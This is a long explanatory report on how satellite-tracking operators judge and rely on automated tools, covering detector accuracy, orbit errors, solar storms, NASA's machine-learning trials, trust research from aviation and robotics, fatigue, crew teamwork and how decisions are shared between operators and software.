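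Oryschak then demonstrated the prototype display in a scripted scenario to people with space operations experience and asked for their opinions. They wanted to see when each spacecraft's systems were last known to be working and how uncertain its position was. The prototype, though designed around operators' decisions, had drawn each spacecraft at a single point, with no indication of uncertainty. Participants also wanted a clearer sign of when the screen was showing a prediction instead of the present, because the watermark was too easy to miss. Oryschak did not measure whether the display led to better decisions.

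## Knowing where a tool is strong and where it fails

Operators do not have time to examine the data behind every output. They must choose which outputs to check, so they need to know in advance when a tool is likely to be wrong.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

The radar company LeoLabs has a manoeuvre detector that checks whether a satellite crosses the radar beam at the time predicted from its last known orbit. Squires, Griffith and colleagues report in *Detection and Characterization of Maneuvers Using a Global Radar Network* that at one setting it caught 77% of manoeuvres, with a false-alarm rate of 0.06%. The 77% covers only manoeuvres that changed a satellite's speed by more than 0.1 metres per second, which made up about a fifth of the 102 in the test data. The detector mostly missed smaller ones. If it missed all of them, it caught about 15% of the 102.

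The team then ran the detector for eight days on 53 satellites of high interest, many of them hard to track. It raised alarms on 12. When the researchers checked by hand against military orbit data, they found manoeuvres by only four of those 12, and by one other satellite that the detector had missed. The detector was therefore right about 44 of the 53 satellites (83%), while one that never raised an alarm would have been right about 48 (91%).

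These counts are per satellite over eight days, so they aren't directly comparable with the 0.06%. A few of the "false" alarms may also have been real manoeuvres that the military data didn't show. Squires and colleagues still accept that the false-alarm rate was higher on these satellites, and they blame poor tracking. An operator who watches such satellites would learn little from either headline figure.

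Expectations tied to specific conditions help operators decide when to rely on a tool. They might expect it to be reliable on well-tracked satellites, erratic on badly tracked ones, and unable to detect small burns. Operators build up these expectations from training, documentation, colleagues and their own cases, but their own cases mostly cover ordinary nights. The solar storm of May 2024 was the first of its size since 2003, so many operators had presumably never seen how their tools behave in one before then.

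### Six conditions that produce errors

Some of the cues in this table come from the cases described below it, and others are inferences from how the software works.

| Condition | What the tool reports | What is true | Cue for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swap places during an observation gap | Two ordinary orbits, or two manoeuvres | Each orbit has the other object's name | Both orbits jump just after a close pass |
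| Closely spaced objects | A named satellite | The name may be a guess | Many similar satellites from one launch |
| Small manoeuvre in noisy data | No manoeuvre | The satellite has left its predicted orbit | It can manoeuvre, and nobody has its owner's plans |
| Long gap | The old orbit, projected forward | The object may be somewhere else | Time since the last observation |
| Solar storm | A normal orbit with a small covariance | Drag has shifted the satellite by kilometres | A storm warning, or many satellites off at once |
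| Inputs unlike the training data | A prediction that looks like any other | The model has little basis for it | A new type of satellite, orbit or sensor |

The satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands in April 2010 and drifted along the geostationary belt for more than eight months. Because it could not manoeuvre, any sudden change in its published orbit had to be a tracking error, which gave researchers an unusual chance to count such errors. Oltrogge and Alfano, in *Determination of Orbit Cross-Tag Events and Maneuvers with Orbit Detective*, found that 52 of its 348 published orbits (15%) were inconsistent with the rest. The errors fell close to the times when Galaxy 15 passed other satellites, which suggests that the software had matched observations to the wrong satellite.

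Oltrogge and Alfano distinguish a wrong match, which produces a brief spike in an object's estimated orbit, from a manoeuvre, which produces a lasting step. An operator can't tell them apart until more observations arrive. The test would also fail if two neighbours were permanently swapped, because both orbits would show a lasting step. The operator would have to notice that both objects had apparently manoeuvred at once. More frequent updates did not seem to help, since often-updated objects had as many inconsistencies as others. Oltrogge and Alfano suggest observing neighbours when they are farthest apart in the north–south direction.

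It can also be hard to tell small satellites apart after a launch releases dozens of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Traffic Management's Tricky Future* cites data showing that as many as 20% of the satellites from such a launch were still unresolved up to 250 days later. NASA warns that until a satellite is identified, a collision warning may go to the wrong owner. The real owner may also struggle to make radio contact because, as Skinner (2021) explains in *CubeSat Confusion*, a narrow antenna beam is hard to point at a satellite whose position is unknown. *GCAT*, an independent catalogue of space objects, flags names as uncertain when its compiler can't tell which of three identical satellites is which and has to assign the names arbitrarily.

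### Small burns and late corrections

The Iridium 33 communications satellite made two routine burns of 2 millimetres per second each about ten hours before it collided with the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 on 10 February 2009. In *Addressing the Debilitating Effects of Maneuvers on SSA Accuracy and Timeliness*, Oltrogge, Cornelius and colleagues reconstructed the encounter with and without the burns. Including them cut the predicted miss distance from 230 metres to 45 metres and raised the probability of collision from 5 × 10⁻³⁴ to about one in 1,000, ten times the common threshold for moving a satellite.

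A collision probability of 5 × 10⁻³⁴ should make an operator suspicious, because nobody can be anywhere near that sure that a working satellite hasn't fired its engine. No detector was likely to help, since each burn was a fiftieth of the size above which LeoLabs reports its 77% figure. The remedy was to ask the owner, who knew about the burns. Matt Hejduk, chief engineer of NASA's collision-risk team, told Breaking Defense's *Space moves* (2023) that sharing manoeuvre plans is "probably the single simplest thing" that would improve tracking.

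Detecting a manoeuvre doesn't immediately correct the estimated orbit. Software that fits one smooth path through several days of observations will average the orbits before and after the burn. In an example from Oltrogge and colleagues, this kind of software was wrong by 100 to 1,000 km for the two to five days it took to recover. Their company, COMSPOC, sells software that recovers faster. According to Breaking Defense, COMSPOC also claims that after a manoeuvre one satellite was more than 5,000 km from where the military's data placed it. An operator using an old orbit estimate should therefore consider how often that satellite usually manoeuvres. Three days without an observation matter much less for a dead rocket stage than for a satellite that fires its engine daily.

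### What a solar storm does to predictions

The storm of 10–12 May 2024 heated the upper atmosphere, which expanded and slowed satellites in low orbit. In *Satellite Drag Analysis During the May 2024 Gannon Geomagnetic Storm*, Parker and Linares (2024) compared the official forecasts of the storm with what happened. Even the latest forecasts underestimated the initial jump by 100 to 300 points on a geomagnetic index that peaked at 400. Once the storm had mostly passed, the latest forecast was far too high. Parker and Linares attribute both errors to an assumption that conditions will stay much as they are. As a rule of thumb, an operator can expect the software to predict too little drag as a storm arrives and too much as it ends.

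Parker told a conference that SpaceX's one-day predictions of its satellites' positions were off by 20 km during a geomagnetic storm, according to SpaceNews' *Geomagnetic storms cause mass migrations of satellites*. "We were pretty confident in those bad solutions," he said. Many owners kept making avoidance manoeuvres based on them. Then nearly 5,000 satellites, almost all of them Starlinks, raised their orbits in a single day, compared with the usual 300 or so, which made the existing predictions useless again. Parker and Linares conclude that conjunctions were very difficult or impossible to identify during the storm and for days afterwards.

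The false confidence arises because most operational space-weather forecasts give no uncertainty, so satellite operators have to guess how far to trust them, as Parker (2024) points out in *Influences of Space Weather Forecasting Uncertainty on Satellite Conjunction Assessment*. Vasudevan, Kumar and Mehta add that models of atmospheric density differ by 20–40% even in quiet conditions, and that this disagreement is seldom reflected in the orbit predictions people act on. A small covariance therefore doesn't show that a prediction is reliable during a storm. A storm warning, or a prediction that keeps shifting back and forth, is a better sign of how far to trust the tool. SpaceNews reported that after the May storm, models moved the expected re-entry of two small NASA satellites from December to September and then to late November.

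Losing track of objects for a few days is more dangerous than it used to be. In *An Orbital House of Cards*, Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025) calculated how long it would take, if all manoeuvres stopped, for two objects in low orbit to pass close enough to risk colliding (within 10 metres for two satellites). The average was 5.5 days in June 2025, down from 164 days in 2018. By their formula, the chance of at least one such pass during three days without manoeuvres would be 42%, up from about 2% in 2018.

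### NASA's test of machine learning

Owners usually wait until the last two days before a conjunction, or even the last few hours, to decide whether to move a satellite. NASA's collision-risk team tested whether machine learning could use the early CDMs to identify dangerous conjunctions sooner or with more certainty. The team had more than 450,000 CDMs from 2015 to 2018, plus simulated conjunctions for some of the tests. Mashiku, Newman and Highsmith compiled the results in *NASA Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis (CARA) Compendium for Artificial Intelligence* in September 2025.

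| Method | Task | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | Sort conjunctions into safe and unsafe, using one measure at a time | 54–77% agreement with simulated outcomes | Too inaccurate |
| Support vector machine | The same | 83% to over 99.9% agreement | The best measure was the ordinary PoC |
| Fuzzy logic | Combine three measures using graded if–then rules | Sensible answers in two clear cases | One heavily weighted measure added nothing |
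| Deep neural network | Estimate risk from one to five measures | Correlation of up to 0.96 with the target, against 0.93 from PoC alone | Used only 1,000 simulated samples |
| Small neural classifier | Flag conjunctions with an unstable predicted miss distance | 85.8% accuracy | As a judge of risk, barely better than a PoC threshold |
| LSTM, a network that retains information from earlier messages | Predict the final miss distance | Average error 211 metres, worst 2,480 metres | Very few dangerous examples |

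The LSTM's results came closest to answering NASA's question. It made its predictions 1.8 days before closest approach on average, and they were accurate to about 200 metres when the miss distance had been steady from one message to the next. Its errors were larger when the miss distance had varied, so it worked best on the conjunctions that an analyst would find easiest. Even an error of that size is large for this purpose. Two burns by Iridium 33 changed the predicted miss distance by only 185 metres, enough to make the difference between a negligible risk and a serious one.

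The huge archive also contained little usable data. A high-risk conjunction had fewer than seven messages on average, and most of those within 5 km had fewer than four. The most complex models had the least data, although they needed the most. The LSTM team was left with 782 events, of which 27 were high-risk.

Mashiku and colleagues also found that simulated conjunctions with the same starting point often developed in completely different ways. Future tracking and routine manoeuvres affect the outcome, and neither follows from physics alone. They conclude that these methods are not reliable or explainable enough to decide whether a satellite should move. They see more promise in using machine learning to pick out the conjunctions that deserve an analyst's attention, and say the deep network needs a trial run alongside normal operations.

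This is good evidence about the models NASA tried, but several of the experiments date from 2019 and used small networks, so newer models might do better. Even a better model couldn't recover facts missing from the messages, such as an owner's decision to fire an engine tomorrow. The data also predate the large constellations, so a model trained on them would today be applied to many conjunctions unlike those in its training data. An operator couldn't see this from an ordinary prediction.

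### Ways to teach operators a tool's limits

Breaking performance down by condition is the most direct way to teach operators a tool's limits, and MITRE's guide recommends it. LeoLabs' results show that an average can hide large differences between conditions, but they don't show that operators make better decisions when they see the breakdown. A useful breakdown would also give the number of cases. The 77% figure comes from only about 20 manoeuvres, so a few more hits or misses would have changed it noticeably.

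A tool can also state its confidence in each output, which helps only if that confidence is itself calibrated. When a calibrated detector reports 80% for many alarms, about 80% of them are true. The usual test groups the outputs by stated confidence and computes:

calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |stated confidenceₖ − share correctₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of outputs in group k and N is the total. The calibration error can be zero even when the stated confidence is wrong for particular kinds of satellite. Suppose a detector reports 80% confidence for each of 200 alarms. Of the 100 alarms on well-tracked satellites, 96 are true, and of the 100 on poorly tracked satellites, 64 are true. Overall, 160 of the 200 are true, so the calibration error is zero, but the stated confidence is 16 percentage points too low for well-tracked satellites and 16 points too high for poorly tracked ones. Developers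 therefore also need to test calibration separately for each condition.

For an orbit, the stated confidence is the covariance, and operators can test it without waiting for a collision. They compare the predicted position x̂ with a precise later measurement x:

ε² = (x − x̂)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − x̂)

If the covariance C is right, ε² averages 3 in three dimensions. If the software reports a typical error of 1 km in each direction and a storm moves the satellite 20 km from its predicted position, ε² is 400. The covariance can also be too large. When Oltrogge and colleagues left one burn out of a simulated prediction, the position was wrong by about 2.5 km after ten days, while the covariance implied an error of 35 km. A covariance that large can dilute the PoC. Mashiku and colleagues recommend more realistic covariances whether or not anyone uses machine learning.

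Software can also warn when a case falls outside the range its developers tested, for example because of a storm, very few observations or an unfamiliar orbit. The closest thing to evidence that this could work is NASA's small classifier, which flagged 85% of the conjunctions with unstable miss distances and correctly passed 86.5% of the others. One of the signals it used was a low number of observations. But a range check can only use the inputs that the tool receives. It would have passed the Iridium conjunction, because the inputs looked normal and didn't include the burns.

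Developers should show these warnings instead of acting on them silently. LeoLabs' orbit software rejects radar readings that don't fit the current orbit, and updates that would change it drastically. This keeps bad data out, but a large manoeuvre could produce the same mismatch, so an operator would want to see the rejected data.

Training on past failures could familiarize operators with rare conditions. Instructors could replay the hours before the Iridium collision with the burns left out, or show a week of Galaxy 15's orbits and ask trainees which changes were real. They would need to mix in ordinary cases, or trainees might learn to suspect everything. No published experiment appears to have tested such training with SSA operators, so its benefit is plausible but unproven.

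Running a new tool beside the old one has better support because it produces results on real cases before anyone depends on them. In a US Department of Commerce pilot that began in December 2022, COMSPOC tracked 100 satellites in medium and high orbits. For 27 of them, the team had independent, very precise positions, so it could measure errors instead of just disagreements. In the example that Oltrogge and colleagues describe in detail, after a burn, orbits that included the owner's planned manoeuvres were about four times more accurate than the military's. COMSPOC supplied the tracking and co-wrote the assessment, which is a reason for caution. The pilot also covered no low orbits, so it didn't test how well the software handles drag.

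### Why knowledge of limits goes out of date

An operator's knowledge of a tool applies to one version of it, used with particular sensors and objects. Suppose a squadron's software takes days to predict an orbit accurately again after a satellite manoeuvres, and the squadron replaces it with software that takes hours. An operator who has learned to ignore the predicted orbit for three days after a manoeuvre will now waste telescope time checking good predictions.

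A change of settings can be harder to notice. LeoLabs' detector can raise an alarm after one radar pass or wait for up to three. The one-pass setting gives earlier alarms, but more of them are false. If someone switches from three passes to one, the alarm looks the same but deserves less trust.

New data sources have a similar effect. Two suppliers can report different probabilities of collision (PoCs) for the same conjunction, so an owner who switches suppliers could see the PoC cross the threshold even though nothing in orbit has changed.

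A tool's limits can also change without any update to the tool. The median time for the US military to catalogue a newly launched object rose from 3.3 days in 2017 to nearly 7.3 in 2023, according to LeoLabs figures reported by SpaceNews. LeoLabs attributed the increase largely to the growing number of launches that carry many satellites at once. By 2023, an operator who still expected a new satellite to appear in the catalogue within four days would often have been wrong.

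When developers update a tool, operators need to know which of their habits no longer apply, and a list of new features won't show this. Developers could run the old and new versions on the same recent cases and show where the results differ under each condition. They should also state whether the meaning of any alarm or confidence figure has changed, and which conditions they have not retested.

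A detector can improve overall while getting worse for some satellites, so analysts need more than the overall figure. Suppose, with invented figures, that an update raises a detector's hit rate from 80% to 88% across 1,000 manoeuvres. The rate rises from 82% to 92% for the 900 manoeuvres by well-tracked satellites, but falls from 62% to 52% for the 100 by poorly tracked ones. Analysts who watch the poorly tracked satellites now have a worse detector, but reading about the 88% rate in a release note would encourage them to trust it more.

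## How errors, false alarms and conditions on shift change reliance

Operators who know a tool's limits still change how much they rely on it from day to day. One visible mistake can lower their trust within a minute, while a long queue of alerts can make them rely on the tool more without trusting it more. Almost all the measurements come from aviation, robotics and laboratory tasks, since nobody appears to have tracked the trust of SSA operators over time.

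### What one error does to trust

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, write that people generally assume at first that automation is perfect, and that any mistake quickly erodes this trust. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how quickly this happens. They showed 75 people pictures and then asked them 40 times to pick the familiar picture from a pair. Each time, participants answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

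| First answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

It took roughly three correct recommendations to make up for a wrong one. At the end, trust averaged 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group.

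Yang and colleagues describe this imbalance as a negativity bias, but an unbiased person would show one too. Suppose someone estimates a tool's accuracy as m, the share of its n past answers that were right. The next answer changes the estimate by:

(1 − m) / (n + 1) if it is right

−m / (n + 1) if it is wrong

If a tool is estimated to be right 75% of the time, a wrong answer lowers that estimate three times as much as a right one raises it. An error should change the estimate more when the tool has a better record.

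The effect of the outcome is harder to justify. When the aid contradicted a participant's correct first answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant followed the aid and by 3.7 if not, although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases. In SSA, this tendency would lead operators to forgive most errors in collision warnings, because the satellites nearly always miss each other.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) used a more realistic task. Twenty-eight people, half of them military pilots, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed aircraft against air defences. In each mission they had to sort five contacts into real targets and decoys. Software combined the aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score for each contact, and participants could inspect the data behind it. After each decision they learned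 whether they were right. Trust averaged 3.82 out of 5 in missions with mostly good recommendations and 2.37 in missions with mostly bad ones. Participants also followed bad recommendations less often, although they still identified fewer contacts correctly in those missions.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust for the rest of a mission. Trust was higher when three good recommendations came before two bad ones than when three bad ones came before two good ones. But the first kind of mission had more good recommendations overall, so the order may not be the cause. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which missions had which recommendations. In *How Can I Trust You?*, trust fell by 31% after a failure early in a drive and by 35% after a late one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

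SSA operators rarely get the prompt feedback that these participants had, so their trust may depend mostly on the errors that are easiest to see, such as a missed observation or a false manoeuvre alarm.

### False alarms and the F-16

Several false alarms give an operator reason to respond less readily to the next alarm, while a miss gives them reason to check even when the tool raises no alarm. False alarms are easier to notice because someone investigates them, whereas a missed manoeuvre is discovered only if the satellite is later found away from its predicted position. A developer who responds only to complaints might therefore reduce false alarms in a way that causes more misses.

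The best field evidence comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS). When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, pulls up and hands control back to the pilot, who can also switch it off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. To learn what pilots would regard as a false alarm, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. An automatic recovery after that point would not be a nuisance. The time between that point and the last moment when the hardest pull-up could still avoid the ground is called the "nuisance budget".

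SSA developers could similarly measure for how many radar passes a detector can delay a manoeuvre alarm before the satellite becomes hard to find again. The comparison with Auto-GCAS is imperfect, because a pilot can usually see at once whether a pull-up was necessary.

Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarised three years of surveys and interviews with F-16 pilots after the system entered service:

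| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

The activation rate is apparently the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery. These pilots did not initially assume the system was perfect, and some units flew with it switched off in the first year. Hobbs and Li cite a pilot who predicted that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn it off. Trust grew despite many early errors. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, found that pilots blamed faults on hardware problems and that activations did not harm the system's reputation.

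Stories of pilots saved by the system also spread through the squadrons, and Lyons describes a video of a student's rescue as a turning point. By 2023, the system had saved 13 pilots, according to Hobbs and Li. However, engineers were improving the system and pilots were receiving more training during the study, so the surveys can't show how much the rescues contributed. A collision-avoidance tool for satellites could hardly produce such a video, since nobody can show that two satellites would have collided if one had not moved.

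Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might fly more aggressively if they trusted Auto-GCAS to save them every time. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as the system gets closer to activating, which helps pilots predict the system but could also help them fly closer to the ground.

### Repairing trust after a failure

Research on robots suggests that fixing a fault does more for trust than apologising for it. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), 90% of participants were willing to try again after one failure but only 63% after two, and an apology only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with repeated failures in which apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to return trust to its earlier level. By contrast, in *Trust Aware Emergency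 Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020), average ratings of a group of drones rose from 2.18 (distrust) to 4.08 (trust) once its faulty behaviour stopped.

Detailed explanations seem to restore trust better than generic acknowledgements, and promises can backfire if the failures continue, according to evidence cited in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026). In a navigation experiment described in *When Robots Say No*, blaming external factors restored the most trust, but such an explanation need not be true. An SSA supplier could blame every bad orbit on solar storms and keep its customers' trust while a software fault went uncorrected. Telling analysts which outputs were wrong, why, and what has changed would be more useful, because they could then check the repair on recent cases.

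### Whether distrust should spread from one sensor to another

When one machine in a group fails, an operator may lose some trust in that machine alone (component-specific trust) or in the whole group (system-wide trust). Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, reports an experiment for the US Air Force in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. Software labelled the vehicles in each drone's photographs as enemy or friendly, and students could accept the label or spend up to 2.5 seconds looking at the photograph. For some students, one drone's labels were right only 70% of the time, while the other three drones' labels were always right.

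Students who did not know the drones' accuracy trusted and checked all four about equally, so distrust of the faulty drone had spread to the others. Students who knew the accuracy figures and received feedback gave trust ratings that better matched the drones' accuracy, but their decisions were only slightly more accurate. Jackson (2026), in *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, also found that when people were handling several tasks at once, an unreliable drone lowered both their trust in a perfectly reliable one and their use of it.

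However, a study of 13 experienced fighter pilots by the Air Force Research Laboratory and two contractors found no such spread. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that a faulty drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other drones. The pilots' expertise or the study's design may explain this. Mator and Piper explain in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* that the faulty drone visibly lagged behind the formation, and pilots who did not report it within 20 seconds were told about it over the headset. Every pilot therefore knew which drone had failed, while Shaw's uninformed students had to work it out. A study of 13 people could also miss a moderate effect, and its lead author told Dolan that others needed to repeat it.

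In a network of telescopes, the right response to a fault depends on its cause. Cloud or a dirty mirror affects one site, while a fault in the scheduler, the predicted orbits or the image-processing software can affect them all. The other three drones in Shaw's study made no errors, so distrusting them was a mistake, but students who saw a wrong label had little reason at first to assume that only one drone was faulty.

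Suppose, with invented figures, that a shared fault spoils every telescope's data on 2% of nights, and that each telescope separately has a 5% chance of a local fault. Any given telescope then has about a 7% chance of producing bad data. Once one telescope has done so:

P(shared fault | one bad telescope) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29

The chance that any other telescope is also wrong rises to about 33%, so the operator should trust the others less until checking one of them. If that telescope's data are good, the fault isn't shared, and the chance that a third is wrong falls to 5%. If its data are wrong too, the chance for a third rises to about 90%.

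Finding the faulty sensor may be the harder part. In the experiment with the group of drones, 51% of participants identified the part of the group that contained the faulty drone, but only 11% directly identified the drone. In SSA, software often combines observations from several sites into a single orbit, which makes it even harder to tell which site caused an error.

### Night shifts and quiet screens

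Satellites need watching around the clock, so the operators' condition matters as well as the sensors'. Stilwell and colleagues apply research on air traffic controllers to SSA. They distinguish fatigue from sleepiness because fatigue also includes slower reactions, lapses of attention and poorer awareness of the situation. For people who normally sleep at night, alertness is lowest at about 3 to 5 a.m. and 3 to 5 p.m. Night workers often don't adapt fully because their family and social lives still follow a daytime schedule. Telescope crews are especially prone to fatigue because they do much of their work at night.

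People perform worse the longer they do the same task, and monotonous or partly automated tasks cause more mental fatigue than intense ones. During the Second World War, radar operators became less likely to detect a signal as their watch went on. Stilwell and colleagues warn that people who only monitor automation may also become complacent. Goldberg and Waltz, in *Bridging the Gap*, cite simulator studies in which pilots cross-checked less and thought more about other things when a flight was uneventful or heavily automated.

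Goldberg and Waltz review several explanations for this loss of vigilance. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an operator can tell a real event from noise and how much evidence the operator requires before reporting one. A tired analyst may become worse at telling real events from noise. An analyst who has seen only false alarms for weeks may require more evidence and therefore miss real manoeuvres. According to expectancy theory, attention falls when people don't expect anything to happen, so Goldberg and Waltz recommend realistic practice alerts in training.

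It is unclear whether analysts should rely on a tool more when they are tired. If an analyst's own checks get worse at 4 a.m. and the tool does not, relying on it more can be sensible. But a tired analyst is also less likely to notice signs that the tool is wrong, such as two orbits that both jump after a close pass. There appear to be no published measurements of which effect is larger in SSA.

### Too busy to check

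Workload can change reliance while trust stays the same. An analyst who needs 20 minutes to check an alert properly can check 24 in an eight-hour shift. If the number of alerts per shift rises from 30 to 60, the number left unchecked rises from six to 36, even if the analyst's opinion of the tool has not changed.

The procedure determines what happens to those 36. If the software acts unless someone stops it, a busy analyst will accept more of its outputs, which will look like rising trust in a log. If nothing happens until someone acts, the same analyst will ignore more alarms, which will look like distrust. Hobbs and Li write that overwhelmed operators may rely on automation more, but in one of Scielzo and Lin's missions, participants who reported higher workload followed fewer recommendations (r = −0.51). That mission began with three bad recommendations, which may have caused both the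 extra work and the lower compliance. Scielzo and Lin also tried to vary workload directly by making some fishing boats hostile, but the change was probably too weak to show how workload affects reliance.

Leaving some alerts unchecked can be the right decision when time is short. But analysts may check alerts in the order they arrive instead of choosing those where a mistake is most likely or would do the most harm. Alerts that operators set for themselves, like those the MACHINA interviewees wanted, could help them choose.

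### Crews that catch each other's mistakes

Crew resource management is training that teaches teams to notice threats and errors, speak up about them and agree on what to do. It grew out of airline accidents caused by poor communication and leadership, including the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in 1977. Goldberg and Waltz argue that SSA crews need it too. They found that NASA's collision-risk team had received some related training, but that no standard course existed for SSA or satellite operators.

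In Goldberg and Waltz's most relevant example, a system issues a conjunction alert late and a tired senior analyst misjudges how serious it is. A junior colleague checks the trajectory and raises the alarm in time for the satellite to move. Goldberg and Waltz present this as a real case but give no date, place or organisation, so it is best treated as an illustration.

A second person helps less if they defer to the first. If two analysts each miss 20% of serious alerts independently, they both miss only 4%. If the junior analyst instead accepts the senior's judgement half the time, they both miss 12%. Goldberg and Waltz point out that strict hierarchies, which are common in space operations, discourage junior staff from speaking up. To be independent, the second analyst also has to look at the data, because two people reading the same wrong number on a screen will probably make the same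 mistake.

Three of the four case studies come from human spaceflight. Before the Apollo 1 fire, poor communication left dangerous design flaws in place, and before the losses of Challenger and Columbia, engineers' warnings did not reach high enough in the hierarchy. On Apollo 13, clear communication between the crew and the ground helped bring the astronauts home. These cases support a general lesson about raising concerns, but they don't show that crew resource management (CRM) would improve decisions about tracking data.

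The fourth case, the collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, is directly about SSA. Goldberg and Waltz blame inaccurate automated predictions and poor coordination between Iridium and the Russian defence ministry. Better teamwork inside one operations centre would have revealed Iridium's two small burns only if someone had asked the company about them. CRM for SSA would therefore have to cover conversations between organisations as well as within a crew.

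### What SSA logs could test

All of these claims about behaviour rest on analogy when applied to SSA. The logs in this table would test them.

| Claim | Where the evidence comes from | What to look for in SSA logs |
|---|---|---|
| A visible error lowers reliance for some time | Laboratory tasks and simulators | How often operators check or override the next outputs after a confirmed error |
| False alarms make people slower to respond | Test pilots | Time taken to open each manoeuvre alert, compared with the recent share of false ones |
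| Distrust spreads between machines | Students with simulated drones; pilots showed no clear effect | Work moved away from healthy telescopes after a fault at another site |
| Fatigue and long watches reduce detection | Air traffic control and wartime radar | Errors caught, by time of day and hours on shift |
| Workload reduces checking | Aviation | Time spent on the supporting data, by length of the queue |
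| CRM helps crews catch errors | Aviation and surgery | How often a second analyst changes a decision, and whether the change was right |

Manoeuvre alerts are a better starting point for studying reliance than collision warnings, because later observations usually show within days whether the satellite moved. The logs would have to record which data an analyst opened and for how long, since a list of accepted outputs doesn't show whether the analyst trusted the tool or lacked time to check it. Stilwell and colleagues propose an international pool of anonymised performance data, which would provide more cases than any one centre has. They stress that people will report errors only if they aren't punished for doing so.

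Logs alone could still mislead researchers about why analysts check less. A solar storm brings more alerts, worse predictions and longer hours at once, so any of these could explain a drop in checking during the storm. Researchers could separate these causes by inserting practice cases with known answers at random times in both quiet and busy shifts. They would tell the analysts soon afterwards which cases were not real.

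## Who sets priorities and approves actions

Some sensor operators wanted people to keep control of MACHINA's priorities because, as Fitzgerald and colleagues explain, people are likely to know things the software has no data on, such as political events or a commander's new intentions. Even an excellent scheduler can therefore get the priorities wrong.

Suppose a commander asks an operator to watch one foreign satellite closely all night because talks with its owner have just broken down. The satellite's orbit is well known, so the scheduling software has given it two observations and assigned the rest of the night to objects whose orbits are less certain. That schedule is good for the software's objective of reducing uncertainty, so a better algorithm with the same objective would not provide the close watch the commander wants.

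One interviewee wanted to enter the missing fact by giving MACHINA a new priority whenever an event called for one. But a priority number does not show whether the commander cares about the satellite's position or about anything that approaches it. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021), a study of how Mars mission teams plan, raises the same problem. Operators need a way to convey their intent to the spacecraft as it makes more of the decisions. Final approval lets an operator correct a schedule for reasons that are hard to enter in advance.

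Hobbs and colleagues point out that operators are responsible for the success of a mission, while engineers are responsible for the design. An operator who would have to explain why nobody watched a satellite has a reason to want to choose what to watch, even if the software usually chooses better.

Some reasons for keeping people involved have little to do with better decisions. For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five space robotics professionals in 2023, most of them managers or executives. One said their company let people abort an operation to increase trust, although an abort at the wrong time could raise the risk. Another had given astronauts tasks that didn't need a human so that they would feel involved, but also worried about operators "grabbing the stick and going haywire". People's wish for control is evidence of what they will accept, but not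 of which arrangement works best.

### Four ways to share a decision

*Using Human-Machine Teaming to Accelerate Operational Trust in Mission Autonomy* (Tschan, O'Brien and Langford, 2021) sets out six levels of delegation, adapted from a scale for the US satellite-servicing experiment Orbital Express. At level 0, a person does everything. At level 1, the person authorises the machine to perform sequences of steps, and at level 2, whole activities. At level 3, the person is "in the loop", which usually means the machine waits for them. At level 4, the person is "on the loop", watching and able to intervene. At level 5, the machine decides and acts independently.

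This table applies four arrangements to a telescope schedule. They differ in how long the person has to intervene and what happens if the person does nothing, neither of which the ladder specifies.

| Arrangement | What the operator must know | Time available | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool advises | Enough to choose a schedule and carry it out | As long as the operator takes, while telescopes wait | The operator is too busy to act, or copies the advice |
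| The tool acts after approval | What the schedule leaves out | Until the first observation is due | Approval comes late, or without a real check |
| The tool acts unless stopped | That a plan is about to run, and whether to object | A fixed window | Nobody sees the notice |
| The tool acts alone within limits | Which limits will matter later | Plenty beforehand, little or none at the time | Something happens that the limits do not cover |

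If the tool only advises, the operator sees the two proposed observations and builds a different schedule. The operator knows the night's work well because they make every choice. However, a schedule for a whole network is too big to build well by hand.

If the tool needs the operator's approval, it prepares the whole schedule and the operator has to notice that the satellite gets only two observations, which is easy to miss in a list of 2,000. The display would need to summarise how many observations each important satellite gets and what has changed since the last approved plan.

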